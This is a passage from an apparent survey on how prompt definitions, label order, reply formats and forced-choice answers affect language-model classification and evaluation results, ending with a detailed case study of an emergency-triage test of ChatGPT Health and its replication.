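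In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) used a test that doesn't change the label names. They added a rule to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the text mentions an elephant, and they added a sentence about elephants to the text. The label should change only when both the rule and the sentence are present. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B did poorly, which suggests that they weren't following the codebook's exceptions closely. The newer models follow definitions better but not perfectly. Mamaev and colleagues used two definitions of assassination, one stricter than the other, so any text that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. Of the texts that the models included under the stricter definition, they excluded between 4.5% and 9.6% under the looser one.

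Models can also stay fairly close to the usual labels when a definition is wrong. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored 0.44 on a hate speech dataset with correct definitions and 0.31 with incorrect ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a logic task, it flagged the definitions as inconsistent and declined to answer, a useful warning that a forced label would have hidden.

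Adding a correct definition usually helps, though the gains depend on the task. In He and colleagues' main test, the models' average F1 score was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for difficult cases. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, found mixed effects in three older models. On 3,480 social media comments, a definition of toxicity raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 69.5% to 73.1%, but lowered PaLM 2's from 82.7% to 81.1% and Falcon 7B's from 31.4% to 24.2%. Since 83% of the comments weren't toxic, always answering "not toxic" would have been more accurate than all three models, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of how well they applied the definition.

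Casanova and colleagues found that definitions, examples and other changes to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that models had made when given just the name of the task. These changes corrected 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence. The researchers suggest asking a model to explain a concept in its own words before using it. Within a dataset, models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. Changing a label's name, for instance from "toxic" to "attacks a protected group", may also help if the definition departs from the label's ordinary meaning.

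### The label set and its order

Adding or removing a label can change which label is correct for a text. Halterman and Keith's 2024 study gives the example of a drone strike on a named person, which a model might reasonably call an assassination. The codebook for political violence in Pakistan has a separate category for drone assassinations, so the right label depends on whether the prompt includes that category.

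An "unclear" label matters most when texts omit facts that the definition requires, as when a news report doesn't give the size of a crowd. Under the strictest protest definition that Mamaev and colleagues tested, Gemma included 9.1% of the texts and called 63.2% indeterminate. If the researchers had allowed only "include" and "exclude", the measured share of protests could have been anywhere from 9.1% to 72.3%, depending on how many of the indeterminate texts were included. A study can make this uncertainty visible by reporting the share of unclear texts and the rule for handling them.

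The order of the labels affects classification even though it shouldn't, as with answer options. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, 21.2% of the assigned labels changed. The models always chose their most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. Accuracy rose only from 61.9% to 62.5%, but the changed labels could still affect a comparison between groups of texts.

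### Correcting a preference for one label

A model may also favor a label whatever the text contains, for example because its name is a common word or appears often in the solved examples. This is label bias. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring it by replacing the text with something empty, such as "N/A". The tester then divides out the preference, much as PriDe does for option letters:

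calibrated P(label | text) ∝ P(label | text) / P(label | "N/A")

Suppose a model gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.75 and "toxic" 0.25 when the text is "N/A". For a real comment, it gives 0.60 and 0.40. Dividing the comment's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.80 for "acceptable" and 1.60 for "toxic", so the label changes from "acceptable" to "toxic".

This correction does harm when the supposedly empty text has a correct label. "N/A" is an acceptable comment, and a good model might give "acceptable" a probability of 0.99. Dividing the model's probabilities for "acceptable" and "toxic" by 0.99 and 0.01 would then label a comment toxic whenever the model gave "toxic" a probability of more than 1%. The method treats any preference for one label as a bias, even when the preference is right because toxic comments are rare.

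Fei and colleagues (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, because a task's vocabulary can bias a model toward a label even when the words are jumbled. Reif and Schwartz (2024) measured label bias in many models and found that a substantial amount often remained after such corrections. These methods cannot fix a mismatched definition, because they only change how readily a model uses a label.

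### How labeling errors affect conclusions

Researchers often want to know what share of texts belongs to a category. Let π be the true share, sensitivity the share of true cases that the model labels correctly, and specificity the share of other texts that it correctly leaves out. Then:

measured share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose 10% of comments are toxic under the researcher's definition. A model with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 will flag 13.5% of comments as toxic (0.09 + 0.045). If the prompt uses a looser definition, sensitivity might rise to 0.95 and specificity fall to 0.85. The model would then flag 23% (0.095 + 0.135), more than twice the true share. It would catch more of the toxic comments, but 59% of the comments it flagged wouldn't be toxic. Because most comments are harmless, a small rise in the error rate on harmless comments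 adds many false positives.

The 23% figure is an error only under the original definition. If the researcher wanted to measure the looser concept, the true share would also be different.

Solving the formula for π gives a correction:

π = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Both examples give 10%, as they should. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. If a researcher measured 13.5% but estimated specificity at 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected share would be 7.8%.

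Errors also distort comparisons between groups. If the model's error rates are the same in two groups, the measured difference between them is the real difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, a real gap of 10 points appears as 8.5, and a small study is more likely to miss it. If the error rates differ, the model can show a gap where none exists. Suppose 10% of comments are toxic in each of two online communities, and the model's sensitivity is 0.90 in both, but its specificity is 0.95 in one and 0.90 in the other, perhaps because the second uses more friendly insults. The measured shares are 13.5% and 18%. With 1,000 comments from each community, that difference would be statistically significant in an ordinary test.

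Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, looked for such false conclusions. They used 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one from human labels. The conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time with the largest models and about half the time with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for classifying ideology or the framing of an issue.

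Many of the wrong conclusions involved results near the usual significance threshold, where the error rate approached 70%. There, a few changed labels can make a significant result nonsignificant while barely changing the estimated difference, and a new sample of human labels might sometimes do the same. But some errors were more serious. For 68% of the real differences, at least one tested combination of model and prompt gave a significant result in the opposite direction. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination indicated a difference. A researcher who tried several prompts and reported only the most convenient result could therefore support almost any claim.

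The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. Many of the prompts were paraphrases of the same instructions, so this is consistent with the effects of definitions described above. A paraphrase can still reverse a particular result, even if paraphrasing has little effect on average.

### Hand labels and their limits

The basic safeguard is to have people label a random sample of the texts and compare their labels with the model's. The sample can also correct the model's estimate:

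corrected share = model's share in all texts − (model's share in the sample − human share in the sample)

If a model flags 23% of 10,000 comments, and in a sample of 500 it flags 24% where people flag 11%, the model overcounts by 13 percentage points in the sample. Subtracting those 13 points from 23% gives a corrected share of 10%. Halterman and Keith recommend this approach in their 2025 paper because it is cheaper than labeling everything by hand and gives an unbiased estimate if the human labels are right.

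The correction doesn't always make the estimate more precise, though. With the error rates above, 500 hand labels alone would estimate the true share with a standard error of 1.3 points. Adding the more accurate model's labels for all 10,000 comments lowers this to 1.1 points, but adding labels from the looser definition instead raises it to 1.6, so in that case the researcher would do better to use the hand labels alone.

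Baumann and colleagues found similar trade-offs. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false findings to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false findings down to the expected level, but could add as much as 60 percentage points to the share of real differences that a study missed.

This kind of correction can't repair a definition that omits something important. In a simulation, Halterman and Keith made peaceful protests slightly increase an outcome and violent ones strongly reduce it. The hypothetical researcher wanted to study peaceful protests, but the codebook didn't mention violence. With 1,000 expert labels and 10,000 simulated model labels, the corrected estimate was still wrong, however accurate the model was. The experts and the model had used the same incomplete definition,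 so comparing their labels couldn't reveal the problem. The size of the bias in a real study would depend on how often the omitted cases occur and how much they differ from the intended ones.

Researchers are less tempted to pick a convenient definition if they choose one before seeing the results. Mamaev and colleagues registered their definitions and analysis in advance, and they recommend reporting how much the labels change under a competing definition and under a paraphrase. Registration shows which definition came first, but that definition may still not suit the research question.

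These methods also assume that each text has one correct label. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so their error rates apply only to the clearer cases. They found no link between how much people agreed on a task and how often models led to wrong conclusions, but removing the disputed texts may have hidden a link.

A better codebook can help when people disagree because the instructions are vague, but more labels won't settle disagreement among people who understand the instructions. Suppose annotators agree that 8% of comments are hate speech and split evenly on another 6%. The share of hate speech is then 8% or 14%, depending on whether the split comments count. A statistical correction will estimate the share under whichever rule the researcher chose, and its error bar will leave out the disagreement, so a careful study should report both figures.

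## Instructions about the form of the reply

An instruction such as "reply with one letter only" can change which answer a model gives, even though it leaves the question the same and should affect only how the answer is written. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models to name a fruit, a color and so on, and changed only the last sentence of the prompt. It asked for either a single word or JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data as named fields, such as {"word": "apple"}. GPT-5.6 Terra answered "mango" in all 20 runs of the one-word version and "apple" in all 20 runs of the JSON version.

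### How an instruction changes the answer

Some instructions leave the model no room to reason. A model that writes out its working can build on each step, but a model that must reply with a single letter has to settle on an answer at its first token. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave four models 100 hard competition mathematics problems, with free reasoning and with four JSON schemas (lists of required fields). Accuracy in percent was:

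| Model | Free reasoning | Answer field only | One reasoning field added | Separate steps | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 91.7 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

GPT-4o lost 39 points when the schema had only an answer field, and adding a single reasoning field restored all of them, so JSON itself was not the problem. The other three models lost little or nothing with the answer field alone, perhaps because they wrote their reasoning outside the JSON. Forced function calling prevents that too, because the model can reply only by filling in the inputs of a program. It cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 60% to 10%.

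A reasoning field helps only if it comes before the answer field, because a model writes its reply from start to finish, and reasoning written after the answer can justify it but can't change it. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that GPT-3.5 Turbo put "answer" before "reason" in every reply to one reasoning task when they used JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return JSON. Castillo (2024) found in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* that Google's software sorted Gemini 1.5 Flash's fields alphabetically, which put "answer" ahead of "reasoning". Renaming the answer field "solution" restored the intended order.

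An elaborate format may also take effort away from solving the problem. Fan's full schema asked for a restatement of the problem, the known values, an approach, steps with checks and a final answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 22 points lower with it than with one reasoning field, although none of its replies hit the length limit. Fan argues that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with the mathematics. But the full schema also made the prompt longer and dictated how to set out the solution, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formatting effort.

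A word limit can shorten the reasoning without removing it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared about 110,000 pairs of free and structured replies to the same questions. The structured reply was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This is only indirect evidence about word limits, because the replies had no word limit and the questions with the largest changes may have been harder.

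Other instructions keep the model from adding caveats or asking questions. Suppose someone asks, "Can I plant my tomatoes outside now?" A sensible reply is "Where do you live?" or "Yes, if the last frost has passed." If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to assume a place and a date, and the recorded "yes" doesn't show that assumption. The forced choices in the political tests described earlier hid caveats in the same way.

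None of this explains why the answers differed between mango and apple, since naming a fruit takes no reasoning and both prompts allowed only one word. The format itself seems to act as a cue. When Parikh asked the 44 models to pick any word, 41% of the answers were "serendipity" in the one-word version and 64% in the JSON version. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean in the one-word version and always did in JSON. Parikh also examined 144 cases in which a model had repeatedly given an answer other than the most popular one, and JSON significantly changed the answers in 53% of them. These cases were chosen for being unusual, and the most popular answer overall stayed the same in 28 of the 31 categories.

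Across all categories, JSON and XML made the models' answers more alike, two other data formats had no clear effect, and putting the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh suspects that the main cause is training models to use software tools, which mostly exchange JSON and XML. The instruction for each format had only one wording, so some of the effect may come from the wording rather than the format. Such shifts matter most in surveys and other tests of opinion.

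### Separators, casing and spacing

Earlier work had shown that scores depend on parts of the prompt that carry no meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar for prompt formats. It kept the words of each prompt fixed, including field names such as "Passage" and "Answer", and varied the capitalization, the punctuation after each name, the spacing between fields and the style of list markers. For example, "Passage: … || Answer: …" and "PASSAGE – … ANSWER – …" would be the same prompt in two formats.

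The program FormatSpread estimates the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst formats. Testing every format on every question would take too much computation, so it tries the formats on small batches and tests those that look best or worst on more questions. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points over 320 formats. The gap grows with the number of formats tried, so the two medians aren't directly comparable.

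The changes also affected rankings. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in another format. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Later models have shown large gaps too. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating the solved examples. Across 30 characters, MMLU scores varied by 18 to 29 points for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, so "?" was exceptionally bad.

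Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of this variation comes from rigid scoring rather than from changes in the model's answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that differed in the wording of the instructions and the style of the options. For Gemma 2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points when they scored the options by probability and half a point when a judge read the written replies. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. Rigid scoring also accounts for most of the variation in Mehta's *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), where Phi-4's accuracy varied by 76 points on average across five reply formats. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of its JSON replies.

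Average scores can stay stable across templates even when individual answers change. In Hua and colleagues' study, human graders found that Gemma 2 was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions they checked, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, the harder science test. On the remaining questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on the template.

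Results from 2026 suggest that the problem has become less uniform across models. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five legal classification tasks with solved examples, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered yes 98.7% of the time, although only about half the correct answers were yes. With a simpler prompt and no examples, it answered yes 45.5% of the time. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), a test on electrical grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was three times as large in its worst prompt format as in its best, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's barely changed. The two models did best with different formats, so a tester can't make the comparison fair by picking one good format for both.

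### Does structured output harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues started a long argument when they reported that JSON and similar formats lower accuracy on reasoning tasks. They also found that the formats often help with classification, perhaps because restricting the possible answers prevents some errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, average accuracy in percent over several prompts was:

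| Model | Free text | JSON, fields not specified | JSON with a schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

Tam and colleagues say that unreadable replies weren't the main cause of the losses. That fits the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which produced almost none. But they report parsing errors in 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K, which could account for most of its 63-point drop.

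In *Say What You Mean*, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that makes software for structured output, blamed the prompts. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and got slightly higher scores with structured output than without it on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

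The differences are too small to support Kurt's conclusion that structure improves performance. The second task, joining the last letters of four names, had 150 questions, so a four-point lead is six answers. Both versions of this task asked for JSON and differed only in whether they used constrained decoding, in which software blocks every token that would break the format. The rerun is therefore good evidence that enforcing a well-described format did little harm, but weaker evidence about the effect of asking for one.

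Castillo, who had no stake in the product, got mixed results with Gemini 1.5 Flash. With the fields in the right order and better prompts, the enforced schema scored 93.0% on GSM8K, up from 47.8% in Tam and colleagues' test and close to the 93.7% for free text. But on a task that required tracking objects as people swapped them, the enforced schema scored 86.2%, well below the 97.2% for free text.

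Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for the format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss came from the request, even though the schemas put a reasoning field before the answer. Letting a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second step significantly raised accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with the one-step method and lowered it in two.

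Scores for three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did not fall on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But when software forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

Structure can also help a model that would otherwise skip the reasoning. When OLMo 3.1 32B answered the logic puzzles in free text, it made a low-effort guess on 16% of questions, and requiring a reasoning field prevented this.

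Fan disputes that newer closed models are immune to format instructions. In Fan's main comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% with free reasoning to 52.5% with the full JSON schema, whereas Lee and colleagues found a gain of about a point for the same model on similar problems. Differences between the schemas explain much of this conflict. Lee and colleagues asked for two fields, while Fan's full schema ran to 1,774 characters and led to replies so long that 49% were cut off at the limit of 2,048 tokens. When the limit was 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0% with the full schema. With one reasoning field, it did slightly better than with free reasoning, so the two studies' results for Haiku are consistent when the schema is small.

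Fan's broader theory is that strong models have spare capacity for formatting and weaker ones don't. GPT-4o-mini's results support this, since raising its token limit barely changed its score (from 34% to 36%). On the easy GSM8K problems, no format made a significant difference for any of the four models. The evidence for strong models is less reliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on the full-schema test at first but only 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated it. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers, but Sonnet's scores in the other conditions stayed stable, so the schema may have been harder for Sonnet than the first result suggested.

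Most of the extreme losses in these studies disappear when the prompt describes the format, the reasoning comes before the answer and the reply has enough space. The open models still lose several points, and GPT-4o-mini still loses more than that with elaborate schemas. Very small models may have more trouble. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, enforced a schema with only an answer field on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The share of replies in the right format rose from 61.5% to 100%, but accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

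### Multiple-choice questions about images

Models that answer questions about pictures are also sensitive to how the prompt sets out the options. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (November 2025), Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues tested seven such models on five datasets. Their 48 formats combined four sets of labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers and Roman numerals), four ways of punctuating them and three ways of separating the options. They also rotated the options, so a preference for one position couldn't explain the results.

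On one dataset, LLaVA-OV ranked second to last when the answer options had labels like "(a)" and were on separate lines, and first when they had labels like "A." and were separated by commas. Its accuracy differed by nearly 50 points between the two formats. The researchers chose these formats to show the worst case, but rankings changed with the format on all five datasets, though least on a dataset of high-resolution images.

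They trace part of the effect to tokenization. Some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the prompt never contains the token "A" that the model has to produce. Several models were less accurate in formats where this happened. Gemma 3, whose tokenizer always kept the label separate, had the most stable scores.

Larger models weren't always steadier, but the gaps were much smaller than LLaVA-OV's. On the V*Bench dataset, GPT-5.2-mini scored between 67.6% and 71.8% and GPT-5.2-nano between 57.2% and 61.4%, so no format could have reversed their order. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32-billion-parameter version in seven of the 48 formats.

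### Testing one instruction at a time

To measure the effect of an instruction, a tester changes only that instruction, keeps the stem, options, solved examples and readout the same, and runs both versions repeatedly. Without repeats, ordinary variation can look like an effect, as in the tests of option order described earlier.

Fan gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same 133 problems from a mathematics competition in both formats, and it scored 96.2% with free reasoning and 91.0% with JSON. It solved ten problems only with free reasoning and three only with JSON. If the format made no difference, each of these 13 problems would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time. The result suggests that the format matters, but chance could explain it.

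Changing an instruction usually changes its length too. Fan therefore included a version about as long as the full schema that asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with the short prompt, 53.7% with the long prose prompt and 34.3% with JSON. About nine of the 28 points lost came with the longer instructions and about 19 with the format. Testing several wordings of each instruction would show whether the effect depends on one phrase, and alternating the versions within a session guards against changes on a provider's servers.

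Accuracy alone can't show how a ban on caveats or clarifying questions affects a model's answers. The tester first has to run the test without the ban and record where the model qualifies its answer or asks for a missing fact. If, on 30 of 100 gardening questions, the model asks where the person lives, the ban makes it guess on those 30. The tester can then check how it answers them with the ban in place.

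## A case in full: chatbots and emergency triage

A medical study that drew wide press coverage in early 2026 combined a forced label, a fixed reply format and a ban on clarifying questions. On January 7, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot for health questions. Two days later, doctors and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it did triage, which means judging how soon a patient needs care. In February, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

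### The 64 responses behind the figure

The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as lab results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 cases by changing the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. This gave 960 prompts.

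Each prompt asked for an explanation of at most 150 words, then one letter, then a confidence percentage. The letters had these meanings:

| Letter | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| A | Stay home and watch the symptoms |
| B | Visit a doctor at some point in the coming weeks |
| C | Get medical care in one to two days |
| D | Leave for the emergency department immediately |

The prompt told the model to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

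Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct answers. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighboring letters. The 51.6% covers only the four vignettes for which D was the sole correct answer. Two describe an asthma attack that an inhaler has only partly relieved. The other two describe diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. With 16 variants each, these vignettes produced 64 responses. ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of them and D in the rest:

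| Vignette | Responses that chose C |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

The under-triage rate was 88% for asthma and 16% for DKA, so the overall rate of 51.6% averages two very different results. If the 64 responses were independent, the standard error would be about six percentage points. But they come from variants of only four vignettes, so the uncertainty about other emergencies is much larger.

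The researchers later tested four more emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. Pooling these with the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The drop shows how much the rate depends on which emergencies are in the test. The lower figure isn't a better estimate, because textbook emergencies are easier to recognize. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the model handled textbook cases correctly but had trouble with cases that involved an "element of time".

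### A referee asks for open answers

The journal, *Nature Medicine*, published the referees' comments and the researchers' replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee doubted that real patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the model answer in its own words and then mapping its answers to the four categories. The referee thought the model might hedge more that way and asked whether the researchers had tried other prompts.

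Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had used a single template and tested no alternatives. They said they had chosen the forced letter because it made the results reproducible and left less to the reader's interpretation. They didn't run the open-ended test, but they listed the format as a limitation, writing that one letter doesn't capture the "hedged, multi-contingency advice" that an open conversation might produce.

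They also argued that 51.6% was probably a lower bound, because real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the vignettes do. That argument is based only on the quality of the information. It leaves out any effect of the letter format and the fact that a chatbot can normally ask for missing details, so the rate in real use could be higher or lower. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations with follow-up questions, whereas the chatbot in the study had to give one recommendation from one prompt.

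The same referee worried that four vignettes were too few to support the study's main claim. After seeing the results for the textbook emergencies, the referee wrote that the model seemed to do better than the paper had first suggested. The referee also pointed out that 960 prompts don't amount to 960 tests if most of the variations make no difference. The researchers agreed and added both points to their discussion but kept the 51.6% figure.

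### One asthma case, with and without the letter

In March, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) described a partial replication in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested GPT-5.2, two Claude models and two Gemini models. They also used 17 scenarios of their own instead of the original vignettes.

With an exam-style prompt like the original, the models chose the correct level 63.6% of the time. The researchers then sent the models messages like those a patient might type and let them answer freely. Two language models sorted the answers into the four levels, and accuracy rose to 70.1%.

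To find the cause, the researchers gave each model one asthma case 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times without. They also tried the full scaffold, with its word limit and other instructions. The share of replies that recommended emergency care was:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% |
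| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The other instructions mattered less than the requirement to answer with a letter. In a smaller test on asthma and DKA, GPT-5.2 got 5 of 10 replies right in the basic letter format. It still got 5 when the researchers added the word limit, the ban on clarifying questions or the instruction to use only the message. Without the letter requirement, it got all 10 right. Fraile Navarro and colleagues concluded that the models recommended emergency care in their own words and that the forced letter made them appear to under-triage.

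The two Claude models did well in both formats, so forcing a letter doesn't always cause this error. Results from the original study's prompts fit the conclusion even less well. On its symptoms-only asthma vignette, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants despite the forced letter, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7. When the researchers removed the scaffold from one of these variants, GPT-5.2 stopped recommending emergency care. The way the asthma case was written affected which model failed and in which format.

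### The original vignettes, in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues later revised their paper and added a larger experiment with six models and the original study's 60 vignettes. They rewrote each vignette as a patient's message containing the same facts, had a physician review the rewrites, and replaced eight of them. They then combined both wordings with both kinds of answer. Accuracy was:

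| Wording | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's message | 84.4% | 78.7% |

In March, patient-style messages with free answers had scored 6.4 points higher than the exam format, but this time they scored 3.1 points lower than the exact original prompt. The best result came from patient-style messages that had to be answered with a letter.

The researchers withdrew their original general claim that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They now write that it "is not supported in general form", and they narrowed the paper's title and conclusions. They attribute the reversal partly to the March scenarios, some of which left out measurements, and partly to the March design, which changed several parts of the prompt at once. They think the most important reason is the step in which judges turn a free answer into a letter.

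The effect was larger on the four emergency vignettes. The table shows how many replies recommended going to the emergency department. It gives both judges' counts where they disagreed about the free answers.

| Vignette | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's message, free text | Patient's message, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
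| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

The same six models could thus produce an under-triage rate of 17% or one close to the original headline figure, depending on the format.

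These rates have the same weakness as the 51.6%, since they come from the same two illnesses. They also can't show that the six models are safer than ChatGPT Health, because the replication used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. This was the reference version, in which nobody played down the symptoms and nothing made it hard to get care. ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies on those versions, and most of its failures came from the other 15 variants.

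### How a plan becomes a C

The free answers to the symptoms-only DKA vignette show where much of the 50% came from. The models wrote that the symptoms looked like DKA and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test.

None of the four letters matches this plan. Even its main recommendation, to see someone today, falls between C, which allows up to 48 hours, and D, which means going now. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often recorded a C. Whenever a judge placed a free answer to one of the four emergency vignettes below D, the judge gave it a C. When the models had to answer the same DKA message with one letter, they chose D every time.

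The judges also disagreed about what the answers mainly recommended. For the DKA vignette in its original wording, one judge found that one of the six free answers recommended going to the emergency department, and the other found that five did.

A judge could instead score the most urgent part of the plan, which would turn many of these Cs into Ds. But that rule would create errors elsewhere. Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. Many patients who could safely wait would then count as emergencies because the model had told them when to stop waiting. (The 60% comes from a keyword search, so it is only approximate.)

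In addition, 37% of the free answers included a question for the patient. In real use, the patient could reply and the model could change its recommendation. A single-message test treats the model's first reply as its final answer, and a forced-letter format makes the model choose without the information the patient would have given.

A physician reviewed a sample of 23 free answers, chosen to include difficult cases, and considered the advice safe in 20. On the 15 most contested answers, the physician's own choice of urgency matched the answer key less than half the time, so some of the recorded errors may reflect disagreement between doctors. For example, the original researchers made the symptoms-only DKA vignette by deleting the measurements from the other version, and they kept D as the correct answer. But a patient with known diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home, so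 asking for a reading is a sensible first step.

The instructions matter too. In a single run, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently it needed care, then choose one of four labels. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%. Accuracy with forced labels can therefore be high or low on the same patient messages, depending on the model and the instructions.

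### What the replication can't separate

Each format produced new replies, so the difference between 50% and 21% could come from a change in the advice, a change in the scoring or both. A model that can give only one letter may become more cautious, since it can't tell the patient which symptoms should prompt a trip to the hospital. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty about the cause among their limitations, although elsewhere they describe the advice as identical.

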